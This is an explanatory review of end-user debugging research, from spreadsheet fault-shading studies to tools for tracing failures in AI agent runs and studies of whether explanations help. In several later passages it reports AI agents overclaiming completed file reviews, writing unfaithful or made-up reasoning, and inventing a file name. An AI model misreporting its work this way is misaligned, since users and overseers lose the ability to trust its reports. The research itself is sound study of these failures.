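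| Cell | After the X-mark on the average | After the correct checkmark | After the mistaken checkmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam average (correct formula) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Midterm percentage (faulty formula) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Final percentage (correct formula) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Now only the average stands out, and its formula is fine. The faulty cell looks no more suspicious than the final percentage. More tests could repair the damage. If a second student's average is also wrong, and she puts an X on it and checks off only the final percentage, the scores become 4, 3 and 2, and the faulty cell is again more suspicious than the final percentage. (The real program grouped scores into a few shades, so a difference of one point might not show.)

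*Blocking* also uses the positions of the marks. Suppose the teacher puts an X on the course average but checks off the exam average, which feeds into it. The checkmark shields the cells that feed into the exam average from the X, so they get only the faintest shade. In one 2004 illustration, a gradebook multiplies the midterm score by 0.4 instead of 0.3. One X-mark on the total and four well-placed checkmarks leave just two dark cells, the total and the weighted midterm. The drawback is that a mistaken checkmark also shields every cell that feeds into the one it marks.

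*Nearest Consumers* uses the fewest computing resources of the methods because it keeps no history of marks. It rates how suspect a cell is by averaging the ratings of the cells that directly use its value, then adjusting that average for the current marks on the cell and on those neighbors.

### What happened with people's own tests

For the 2005 study, 20 students with no programming experience tested and corrected a gradebook and a payroll spreadsheet. Each contained five faults that other people had made when trying to build the same spreadsheets. The researchers recorded the marks the students made and replayed them through nine versions of the tool, each pairing one of the three methods' ways of storing information with one of their ways of turning it into shades. The students saw only one version, so the study shows what the others would have displayed but not how people would have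 responded.

Ruthruff and colleagues scored each version by subtracting the average suspicion of the correct cells from that of the faulty cells, counting only shaded cells. A score above zero means the faulty cells were darker on average.

The choice of shades mattered more than the choice of what information to store. With the information that Nearest Consumers keeps, the score after the first X-mark in the gradebook was 0.39 if shading started at the palest level and 1.50 if it started in the middle. This may be partly because a tool that starts at the palest shade can't go any paler when the user checks off a correct cell. Nearest Consumers' lightweight way of storing information did particularly well compared with the others.

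In the gradebook, the shading got worse in all nine versions between the first X-mark and the last test before a student edited a formula, even as students entered more marks. Their marking mistakes probably contributed. In the gradebook, 9% of checkmarks and 6% of X-marks were wrong. In the harder payroll spreadsheet, 21% of checkmarks were wrong but only 3% of X-marks. Mistakes affected 74% of the debugging sessions.

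Mistakes affected some methods more than others. In gradebook sessions that included a mistake, the information kept by Test Count made faulty cells slightly paler than correct ones (−0.11), even with the best way of choosing shades. The other two kinds of information still made them darker (0.58 and 0.59). Many fault-finding methods for professional programmers assume that every test result is right, which is clearly not true here.

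### How people search

The 2004 study is more informative about how people use the shading. Ten business students with no programming experience, five of whom had the shading, thought aloud while they debugged two spreadsheets. The students with shading found the fault behind 37 of the 59 failures they noticed, compared with 28 of 49 for the others, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

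How the students searched seems to have mattered more. Some opened formulas in no particular order, while others started at the wrong value and followed the links back from cell to cell. Either approach worked when the fault was in the cell with the wrong value. When the fault was in another cell, all 16 successes came from following the links. In seven of those cases, the student had first opened formulas at random without finding the fault.

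Shading draws people toward the better approach because it shows only the cells that contributed to the wrong value. After placing an X-mark, students began 77% of their searches at the darkest cell. One student stuck on the payroll spreadsheet placed an X-mark, followed the shading, and corrected the last three faults in seven minutes.

In one case from the study, a mistaken checkmark hid a fault. A student had checked off the faulty cell, the weighted midterm. He later noticed that the total was wrong and put an X on the total, but the faulty cell was shaded the same as five correct ones. "I'm not sure if that tells me anything," he said, and he took more than six minutes to find the fault. Without the checkmark, the faulty cell would have been one of the two darkest. Another student in a similar position did nothing for nearly seven minutes. Only 11 of the 241 checkmarks in the group with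 shading were wrong, but they hindered three of its five members. All 15 of the group's X-marks were right.

### What gets in the way

*Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging* (Ruthruff and Burnett, 2005) lists obstacles that apply well beyond spreadsheets. End users rarely know the ideas behind testing tools and are unlikely to study them, so they may not understand why a tool rates one cell as more likely to be faulty than another. If they don't understand the tool's advice, they are less likely to trust it. They tend to start debugging as soon as they see one wrong value, when the tool has almost no information, and some of the input they give it is wrong.

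Users also weigh the effort of learning a tool against a benefit they haven't seen yet. Ruthruff and Burnett draw on Alan Blackwell's model of *attention investment*, in which people try a new technique only if the likely gain seems worth the attention it takes and the risk of wasted time. In the 2004 study, students generally turned to X-marks only when they were stuck. One student's first X-mark shaded nothing except the cell he had just marked, because only typed-in values fed into it. He placed no more X-marks, even when he got stuck on the payroll spreadsheet and repeatedly said he was confused. A debugging tool may therefore have to be useful the first time someone tries it.

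In earlier work that Ruthruff and Burnett cite, Amy Ko and Brad Myers recorded 29 breakdowns in people's knowledge, attention or strategy during debugging. Shading can help with attention and strategy, but the teacher can't learn from it that the midterm was out of 80.

### Asking why something didn't happen

A user can put an X-mark only on a wrong value, but sometimes the failure is that nothing happened. Ko and Myers built a tool called the Whyline for Alice, a system for programming 3D scenes. As Ruthruff and colleagues describe it, the user asks a question beginning "Why did" or "Why didn't", and the Whyline displays part of the chain of program steps behind the answer. The user can move through this chain, expand it and compare it with the answers to earlier questions. For instance, if an animated skater never jumps, the user could ask why and see which condition was false.

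This kind of question suits the shop owner, who wants to know why a customer didn't get a refund. A Whyline for her agent would show the comparison between 35 and 30 days, and the order date used to calculate the 35. She wouldn't need technical vocabulary or have to guess where to begin.

The Whyline can find the cause of a failure because it works from the program that ran. A tool can't follow an agent's decisions back through a program in the same way. It could only link the refusal to earlier lines of the trace, which may not contain the real reasons.

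### Where an agent's faults lie

As Huo and colleagues point out, a bad decision can take many steps to show, so someone who reads only the last few steps of a run may see the symptom and miss the cause. The critical error doesn't reliably fall in any one part of the run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) presents 486 failed runs in which people marked the critical error. The runs averaged about 29 steps in one set of test tasks and 120 in the other, and the critical error often came in the middle or later. But *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) finds that decisive errors tend to come early in the failed runs in Who&When, a collection that Zhang and colleagues made for their work on automatic attribution. The difference may come from the tasks, the agents or the definition of a critical error.

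The type of fault matters as well as its position, because the type determines who can fix it. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined 170 failed runs by hand, marked the first failure from which the agent never recovered, and sorted these failures into nine types. In 39 of the runs, an agent handled orders and returns for a simulated shop, with a language model playing the customer. Seven of the types occurred in those 39 runs, and the middle column of this table gives invented examples from the raincoat shop.

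| Type of fault | Example | Failed shop runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information about what the user wants | The agent can't tell which of two coats the customer is returning | 13 |
| Departing from instructions or the plan | It pays a refund without checking the return date | 8 |
| Misreading a tool's output | It reads a delivery date of 12/3 as 3 December | 8 |
| Misunderstanding the user's goal | It counts the 30 days from the order date | 6 |
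| No tool for the request | It has no way to phone the courier | 2 |
| Invented or omitted information | It makes up a delivery date | 1 |
| System failure | The order database doesn't respond | 1 |

In 19 of the 39 runs, the problem was that the agent lacked information about what the person wanted or misinterpreted it. A user can often help with that by adding a few words, but can do much less about a model that misreads dates or a database that is down.

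The proportions vary with the type of task. Among 44 failed runs on web and file tasks, only four fell into those two types, while nine failed because a safety rule or an access restriction blocked the agent. The simulated customers may also have left out more, or less, than real customers would.

### Tools for reading a run

Several recent tools help people search an agent's run for the cause of a failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, AGDebugger, which lets a person go back to an earlier point in the run, edit a message, and have the agents continue from there. The person can then test a guess about the cause, which they couldn't do just by reading the run. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) observes that AGDebugger mainly helps developers after they have identified and understood a failure. The shop owner could use it to try out "counting from the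 delivery date", but she would first have to suspect the date.

Sheng and colleagues' tool, DiLLS, focuses on the search for failures. It summarizes a run at three levels: the overall plan, the actions within it, and the detailed log. Twelve people who had built multi-agent systems each examined two failed runs for up to 20 minutes, one with DiLLS and one with a plain chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. Their average confidence in their findings was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log.

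The participants also agreed with one another more. Three people examined each run under each condition, and 58% of the reported failures were found by all three with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the log. This is encouraging, but the comparison counts reported failures without checking them against a list of known faults. A summary that highlights certain steps could also increase agreement by directing everyone to the same wrong step, and the participants' greater confidence would then be misplaced.

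*XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool intended also for people with less technical knowledge. It turns the log into a flowchart, lets the user comment on each step and edit the agents' instructions, and uses a language model to grade each step's output. Eight of the researchers' colleagues used it to improve two badly configured groups of agents, one that designed a web page and one that wrote part of an academic paper. They rated it higher than a combination of raw logs and a commercial tool for developers.

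The study measured only participants' opinions. In later work, Wang and colleagues plan to measure how long people take to find errors and how accurately they correct them. The participants liked the flowchart most and found the comment feature least useful, though they had only 20 minutes per session. Some copied the model's criticism straight into the agents' instructions. One said the criticism was sometimes "even more thorough than my own". Copying saves effort, but it can also put a wrong diagnosis into the instructions without anyone examining it.

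These studies provide very little evidence about ordinary users. All 12 participants in the DiLLS study were developers. In the XAgen study, four of the eight participants said they had extensive experience building AI systems, and only one had none. The spreadsheet studies are still a better guide to what people without programming experience can do, although they involved only 30 students and much simpler systems.

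### Having a model find the faulty step

Even experts take a long time to read a run. The people who labeled the runs for AgentRx needed 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, or 62.5 hours in all. The shop owner won't spend that long on a single refund, which is a strong reason to automate the search.

The simplest method is to give the whole record to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues tested this and other methods on Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. They define the cause as the earliest decisive error, the first mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to Ma and colleagues, the best models at the time identified the right step in less than 10% of cases.

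Models have improved a great deal since then but still miss most causes in long runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models named the exact step in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer runs, which average 29. The range for longer runs is rough, since the percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 of them. The models were better at naming the responsible agent in a group, doing so in 57% to 82% of runs across both sets. That helps a developer who maintains several agents, but not someone who has only one.

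A model that scores low may still have the information it needs. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small open models. For one model, the best prompt found the faulty step in 14% of the short runs, while the classifier found it in 48%. Better methods of extracting what a model has already computed might therefore improve diagnosis, though the researchers haven't shown this for the large commercial models.

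AgentRx writes rules based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy, and the run so far, and then checks each step against them. In one run, an agent said that a shop had 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a rule that the number must match the product list, recounted the list, and recorded the mismatch. Once the steps are checked, a language model reads the violations and picks the first failure that the agent didn't recover from.

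With the best setting for each kind of task, AgentRx found the exact step in 43% of the simulated shop runs, compared with 30% for a model that read the record without this evidence. On web and file tasks, the rate rose only from 33% to 36%, and the chosen step was still at least 12 steps from the right one on average. On cloud-service incidents, AgentRx reached 82.5% and the model alone 80%, but those runs had a median of only three steps.

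The evidence can also be misleading. In one run, an agent based its plan on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. AgentRx identified a safety block at step 51 as the cause of the failure, but the block, though a real problem, was a later consequence of that assumption.

### The disputed answer key

These percentages assume that somebody knows the true cause of each failure, and often that is unclear. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 runs from Who&When and considered the official answer uncertain in 14 of them. In nine of those runs, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In five, two agents shared the blame, as when one told another to click on a button that didn't exist and the second clicked on something unrelated. In seven, the researchers saw no clear error at the official step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

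GPT-5 named the official step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones, so some of its apparent failures may have been reasonable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that earlier reports of poor performance mostly reflect the design of the tests, since a failure often has several plausible causes.

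Experts sometimes disagree too. When they labeled runs independently for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), their agreement was 0.64 on the faulty step and 0.72 on the responsible component, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Since experts can't always agree on the step, a tool that shows an ordinary user one red step with no alternatives overstates how precisely the failure can be located.

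One solution is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger collection, Who&When Pro, built by planting one error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that the error caused to fail. It contains 12,326 failed runs, and the official answer for each is the step where the error was planted.

However, a planted error may be easy to recognize without understanding why it is an error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time, so it couldn't check whether the step contradicted an earlier one. It still found the planted error in 95% to 100% of the runs from two agent systems. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so a program could find the error just by locating where the reasoning stopped.

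Such clues are much less useful for errors that agents make on their own. In another collection that Xu and Gao examined, a similar classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older language model, found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a tool would find the fault in the raincoat shop.

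Ma and colleagues test each diagnosis instead of comparing it with an expert's label. Their system, DoVer, picks a step that may have gone wrong, edits the instruction or plan at that point, and runs the agents again from there. This fixed 18% of the failures in one set of tasks, 28% in another, and 49% in a set of math problems run with different agent software. For someone who mainly wants the task done, a repair that works may be more useful than a diagnosis that matches an expert's.

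A successful rerun doesn't prove the diagnosis was right, because the agent might have succeeded without the edit. Repeating the run several times with and without the edit would give stronger evidence.

### What the user has to supply

AgentRx also tries to name the type of fault, and its results show where users need to help. On the simulated shop runs, it named the right type in up to 47% of cases. In Barke and colleagues' breakdown by type, two versions of AgentRx correctly labeled all or most of the misread tool outputs, but none of the failures caused by missing information about what the user wanted, which was the most common type.

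The sample is only 13 runs, but a plausible reason for the result is that a misread number contradicts something else in the record, while a wish missing from the record does not. In the raincoat shop, AgentRx could easily write a rule that counts from the order date, and the agent's refusal would satisfy it.

Automatic attribution also starts from a run already known to have failed, and researchers often give the model the correct answer as well. In daily use, the user has to supply both. "This is wrong" is enough to start a search, but "this customer should have been refunded, because the coat came back 24 days after delivery" is much better, because the model can compare 24 with the agent's 35. The difference of 11 days is the delivery time.

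The same applies when someone without programming training asks an AI to write a small program. A program that calculates refunds with fixed code is easier to trace than an agent's run, because a computer can repeat it exactly and follow each value back, much as Forms/3 does with formulas. The owner couldn't read the faulty line, but she might not need to, because agents fix bugs in web applications fairly reliably once they have a bug report. She could write a useful report by giving the order, the result she got and the result she expected.

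## Explanatory debugging and whether explanations help

In a bug report, the shop owner states the result she expected. In explanatory debugging, she would also correct the system's reason for the result it gave. Kulesza, Burnett, Stumpf and their colleagues developed the method between 2010 and 2015, mostly on programs that sort text. Those programs can calculate an exact explanation for each decision, but agents can't, so it is unclear how much of the method applies to agents.

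### The first prototypes

Social scientists often label each passage of an interview transcript with a category such as "seeking information". A program can learn to do this from examples, but most studies are too small to supply enough. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) looked for a way to let people explain the program's mistakes to it rather than supply more examples.

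In a first study, done on paper, nine students corrected labels that they believed a computer had assigned. At first, nearly all thought the computer looked for single words. After reading explanations of the labels, seven thought it also used relationships between passages or words, and five thought it used combinations of words. Explanations could therefore change people's mental models within an hour, but the students still expected a probability to work like a fixed rule.

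Next, 74 people each used two of four versions of a working prototype. Every version showed reasons for each label, such as the presence of a certain word, and let people delete these reasons or add their own. The basic version had only these features. A second version added details about the program's rules, such as how many passages each rule could affect. A third added information about the program's predictions, including the confidence level of each one. The fourth included both additions.

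Only the version that added just the information about predictions led to significant improvement. With people's explanations, the program's accuracy score averaged 18% higher than with their labels alone, but individual results ranged from 33% lower to 204% higher. In the other three versions, many corrections did more harm than good, so showing people more of the program's rules didn't help them fix it.

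Some participants also began to defer to the program. One used its confidence display to decide whenever unsure of a label, and another said, "I felt like I HAD to agree with the program." This is a serious problem for a debugging tool, which depends on the user's own judgment of what is correct.

The 2011 version sorted email. Its user could ask why a message wouldn't go to a certain folder and see a bar for each word the program considered. The user could drag a bar up to make the word's presence count more toward that folder, or down to make its absence count more. Kulesza and colleagues watched 11 pairs of students, none with a background in computer science, use it for 40 minutes each.

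The pairs ran into an average of 29 difficulties per session, and no fewer at the end than at the beginning. In 40% of cases, they couldn't decide which word or message to change, understandably, since the messages contained about 6,000 different words. In another 28%, they couldn't work out how a change would affect, or had affected, the program's other predictions. They asked most often for specific advice about what to change.

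Even a valid correction could make the program worse. If one folder had received many more messages than the others, the program tended to put almost everything there, and a few corrections could wrongly move dozens of messages. The shop owner has only a few sentences of instructions to search, so she should find it easier to choose what to change. But she would still have trouble foreseeing side effects, such as the refund for a coat that a customer had collected in person months earlier.

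### Sound and complete explanations

Many commercial systems give very short explanations, on the theory that users won't read long ones. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested this theory with a program that recommended songs. They called an explanation *sound* to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system.

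If a refund agent considers both the order date and how often the customer has returned things, an explanation that mentions only the order date is sound but incomplete. It would be unsound if it presented a 30-day refund limit as absolute when the agent sometimes makes exceptions.

The song program combined 100 decision trees, each testing features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to its recommendations and read explanations on paper. The researchers made some explanations less sound by describing a simpler program in place of the real one. In one version, the simpler program was a single test of one feature. They made some explanations less complete by leaving out information such as an overview of the whole process.

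Three of the four best mental models belonged to people whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete, although the researchers had expected a medium level of each to work best. Most people who got the medium version had poor models. People whose explanations were sound but incomplete also did badly, and they tended to concentrate on one complicated sheet and ignore the others. People who got complete but oversimplified explanations thought the effort was worthwhile but trusted what they read the least. One of them couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness.

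Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. However, all 17 participants assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though one of the sheets listed everything it used. A complete explanation does little to correct such assumptions if people don't realize that it is complete.

### The principles in EluciDebug

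By 2015, Kulesza and colleagues had turned these lessons into seven principles and built them into EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages into two folders. The first three principles concern the explanation, and the other four concern the user's corrections.

| Principle | How EluciDebug follows it |
|---|---|
| Be sound | The size of each word in an explanation reflects its actual effect on the prediction |
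| Be complete | One panel lists every word the program uses, and explanations also show the effect of folder size |
| Don't overwhelm | The program starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | People can add or remove words in the list and drag a bar to change a word's importance |
| Be reversible | An undo button can take back any number of changes to the list |
| Always honor feedback | The program keeps a correction from losing influence as it learns from more messages |
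| Show small changes | Arrows show changes in confidence, and a gray background marks messages that would now go to the other folder |

The second and third principles conflict. If a program uses 10,000 words, a complete explanation has to list them all, which makes it unreadable. Kulesza and colleagues avoided the conflict by simplifying the program so that a short list could be complete. In their tests, accuracy didn't improve when they raised the number of words from ten to 50.

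The other principles are partly meant to keep people involved. Earlier research on learning thermostats found that people stop giving feedback to a system that seems to ignore it. If a correction has only a small effect, a user may think it had none, so the program has to show the effect.

### How one correction affects other messages

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, so it estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder:

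*P*(word | folder) = (*weight* + *count*) ÷ (*total of all weights and counts for the folder*)

The count is how often the word appears in messages the user has already put in that folder. The weight is normally 1 for every word, which keeps a word absent from a folder from getting a probability of zero. When the user drags a word's bar up, the program raises the weight, as if the word had appeared in that folder more often.

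Suppose the program counts just three words. In the hockey folder, "ice" has appeared twice, "bat" never and "player" four times. In the baseball folder, "ice" has never appeared, "bat" has appeared twice and "player" four times. Each folder's total is 9, which is six appearances plus a weight of 1 for each of the three words. The probability of "ice" is (1 + 2) ÷ 9 = 3/9 for hockey and (1 + 0) ÷ 9 = 1/9 for baseball. If the folders are equally likely to begin with, a message containing only the word "ice" is 75% likely to be about hockey, since 3/9 is three-quarters of 3/9 + 1/9.

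But the user gets messages about pitchers who put ice on their shoulders, so she raises the weight of "ice" for baseball from 1 to 6. This also raises the folder's total from 9 to 14, which makes the word's probability there 6/14. That is more than 3/9, so the program now puts the message under baseball.

| Message | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| "ice" | 75% hockey | 56% baseball |
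| "bat" | 75% baseball | 66% baseball |
| "player" | 50% for each folder | 61% hockey |

The user did not adjust "player", but a message with that word now goes to hockey. The word's probability for baseball has fallen from 5/9 to 5/14, because the probabilities in a folder must add up to 1 and "ice" now takes a larger share. The program's confidence in "bat", one of its best clues, has also fallen.

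Nobody would do this arithmetic while sorting email, and with more than a thousand messages, the user couldn't guess which ones would move. She needs to see the changes immediately to judge whether her correction was worth making, and she needs a way to undo it if it wasn't.

### What the explanations achieved

To test EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Each person had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. The program began with five messages about hockey and five about baseball, and there were 1,185 more to sort. Forty people saw the explanations and could correct them. The other 37 could teach the program only by labeling messages.

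The researchers measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1. A program scores high if it finds most of the messages that belong to a topic and most of the messages it assigns to that topic belong there.

| | With explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words selected during the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labeled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
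| Mental-model score (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

In the program that people used, explanations led to better results with about a quarter as many labels. After the session, the researchers recalculated the predictions using every word in the messages each person had labeled. The group without explanations then did better, because its members had labeled almost four times as many messages. When the researchers compared people after equal numbers of actions, the group without explanations never did better than the other group.

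Keeping a program simple enough to explain can also make it perform worse. The labels-only group's labels produced a score of 0.77 when the program used ten words and 0.94 when it used all of them. That difference of 0.17 is about twice the advantage that explanations gave people in the simpler program (0.08). If examples are plentiful and easy to label, it may be better to use a more complicated program and explain less.

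The shop owner, by contrast, has few examples but already knows the rule, like the engineer with too few emails about hockey.

The mental-model scores were 52% higher with explanations, but this probably overstates how much people learned. The test asked participants how the program would sort some new messages and why. During the test, only the group with explanations could look at a list of important words like the one in EluciDebug. Most of the gain came from words that had no obvious connection to the topic but would have appeared on the list. Both groups did poorly on the effect of folder size, averaging 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

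Kulesza and colleagues also found that people with better mental models tended to produce more accurate programs. The correlation was weak (0.28) and combined both groups, so it could partly reflect that the group with explanations did better on both measures. The experiment is good evidence that people can use explanations to improve a simple program when examples are scarce. It didn't test whether explanations help people tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

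### When the system writes its own explanation

EluciDebug calculates its explanations from the same numbers as its predictions, whereas a language model writes an agent's explanations. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what led to the decision, which is close to what Kulesza and colleagues meant by *sound*.

The reasons a model states for its answer are often unfaithful, meaning they don't match how it reached the answer. One common test is to put a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, mention such hints less than 20% of the time when they rely on them. They are still more faithful than other models. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that produce a made-up derivation to support an answer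 supplied in the hint, and models that correct a mistake internally but leave the wrong step in their written reasoning. Someone debugging from that text could spend a long time on a mistake that had no effect on the answer.

People also have trouble seeing which parts of such a text matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 university graduates 50 questions about models' solutions to simple math problems. Each question asked which of four earlier sentences would, if removed, change a later one. Participants answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

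In one solution, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence that gave the same distance was an obvious choice, but removing it made no difference, because the model could still get the distance from the original problem. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The experiment shows that readers are bad at tracing influence through a model's reasoning. They might still be good at spotting a false statement in it, which is easier and often more useful.

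Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by having a model finish its solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first remark didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

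Du and colleagues found that AI judges could only partly identify the important steps from the text. A judge trained for the task did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, which is encouraging because those solutions need debugging. But the study used small models and didn't test human readers.

The problem extends to agents. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) notes that an agent's plans and the reasons it gives for using a tool may be plausible justifications that don't determine what happens. Agents also misreport their own work, as in the pizza order with the missing item. *MCAIR* (2026) treats false reports of completion as mismatches between the report and the record, without assuming the agent meant to deceive.

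Such mismatches can be common in long, tedious tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents based on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, on reviewing collections of files. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it, yet in 68% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

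The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The rates would probably be lower for everyday tasks, because Smyth and colleagues designed theirs to be demanding. They identified the unread files by running a program on the log of the agent's actions, and an agent's developer could do the same and show the user which files the agent hadn't opened.

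### When the user edits an instruction

The principle of always honoring feedback is much harder to satisfy with an agent than with EluciDebug. EluciDebug puts a user's new weight directly into its formula, whereas an agent's model has to interpret an edited instruction and may not follow it, as happened in some of the failed runs that Barke and colleagues examined.

An edit can also have unexpected effects. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for odd behavior in language models, changes the prompt, and reruns the model to see what made the difference. In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline when the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the system changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love".

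In another case, closer to what might happen in the raincoat shop, a model made up a file name for a tool it was using because it had been instructed to reply in a fixed format with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The instruction about format affected whether the model reported a problem, much as the correction to "ice" affected messages about players.

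Karvonen and colleagues picked these examples by hand from behavior their system had flagged as unexpected, so the examples don't show how often edits go wrong. The models they studied were also weaker than the best current ones.

They also gave an AI three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the model's behavior. None of the tools improved on the predictions it made from the conversation alone. But the researchers point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see whether the behavior changes. A full investigation with their system includes five to 15 such experiments and typically costs $1 to $2.

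Software could run the shop owner's old and new instructions on last year's returns, without sending any money, and mark each return whose outcome changed, as EluciDebug does with gray backgrounds. After she added "counting from the delivery date", she would see that the disputed coat now gets a refund. She might also see a refund for a coat that a customer collected in person last autumn. The software would need to run each case several times, because the agent's decisions can vary.

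### Usefulness and overreliance

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a variation. People predicted better when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer. The explanations came from GPT-4, now an old model, and the questions were short and factual, but the result is still evidence against dismissing a model's stated reasons altogether.

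The shop owner could benefit in the same way. If the agent writes that it declined a return because 35 days had passed since the order, she can predict that it will also decline a return the next time a delivery is slow. If she tests this prediction and it is right, she has found something worth fixing, even if she never learns what happened inside the model.

Explanations have helped people less in judging whether an answer is correct than in predicting what the answer will be. The danger is *overreliance*, accepting a system's output when it is wrong. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a list of requirements and assumptions to an agent's trace, people caught no more errors and were more confident when they missed one.

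People's impressions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it works. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested AI-written versions of Python error messages. The new messages didn't significantly improve how often people fixed the error, how long they took or how many attempts they needed. The paper warns that explanations may feel clearer without improving repairs, and suggests that the longer messages may have been too wordy for short tasks, especially for less skilled participants.

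The order in which people see the details may matter as much as the amount. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that detailed explanations of an AI model's training data didn't consistently lead to better critiques than summaries when everything appeared at once. When people could reveal the same details step by step, they took in more without reporting much more mental effort than people who read summaries. An agent could therefore start with "Declined: 35 days since order date" and let the user open the order, the rule and the calculation.

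The evidence favors explanations that people can act on over those they can only read. EluciDebug helped people because they could change the words and see what happened. There is much less evidence that reading an agent's reasons helps people notice its errors, and some evidence that doing so makes them too confident.

### What an agent can show exactly

Supporters of explanatory debugging can reply that a user doesn't need to see inside the model. An agent also depends on things outside the model that the user can read and edit, such as stored instructions and plans. This is a good reply, but stronger for some of these things than for others.

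Software can show a stored instruction word for word and list the agent's actions from the log. Both displays are accurate, but neither shows how the model interpreted the instruction. A plan is less reliable because the agent may not follow it. The agent's own list of assumptions could leave out the one that matters. If the list does include an assumption such as "the 30 days start on the order date", the owner can correct it, and the software can save her correction as an instruction.

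Undo can restore yesterday's instruction, but it can't recover money that the agent refunded in the meantime. This is another reason to try an edit on old returns before using it on new ones.

For a rule as simple as the owner's, the developer could go further and have ordinary code do the calculation instead of the model. The code would subtract the delivery date from the return date, and the agent would have to use the result. The explanation "24 days since delivery, limit 30" would come from the same numbers as the decision, as explanations do in EluciDebug. If the owner switched a setting from "order date" to "delivery date", the change would apply to every return.

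The disadvantage, as the experiment with ten words showed, is that a system simple enough to explain exactly can also be less capable. Fixed code can't decide what to do about a customer who sent a coat back late because she was in the hospital. The owner could let the model handle such cases, but then she would again have to read its reasons and decide whether to believe them.

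## Gender, problem-solving styles and inclusive design

A debugging tool can help only the people who try it, so the support view depends partly on who those people are. Researchers have studied this mainly by comparing women and men, and much of the work comes from Laura Beckwith, Margaret Burnett and their colleagues at Oregon State University. The group later focused more on *problem-solving style*, a person's usual way of approaching unfamiliar software, such as tinkering or reading everything first.

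### Who tries an unfamiliar feature

In *Effectiveness of End-User Debugging Software Features* (2005), Beckwith, Burnett and colleagues asked 27 men and 24 women to debug spreadsheets in a program that lets users mark right values with a checkmark and wrong ones with an X. All the participants already knew how to edit formulas. In a tutorial, they learned about the checkmarks and the arrows between cells, but they had to work out for themselves what the X-marks did.

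Women in the study scored lower on average than men in self-efficacy, or confidence, at finding and fixing spreadsheet errors. They also took longer to try the checkmarks and arrows, were less likely to keep using these or the X-marks, and relied more on editing formulas.

Women and men fixed about the same number of errors, but women were more likely to add new ones that they never fixed, probably because they relied on editing formulas, which is the only way to add an error. More women than men said they had feared the X-marks would take too long to learn, yet the women understood them about as well as the men did. Their low confidence did not match their ability, and it may have kept them from using a helpful tool.

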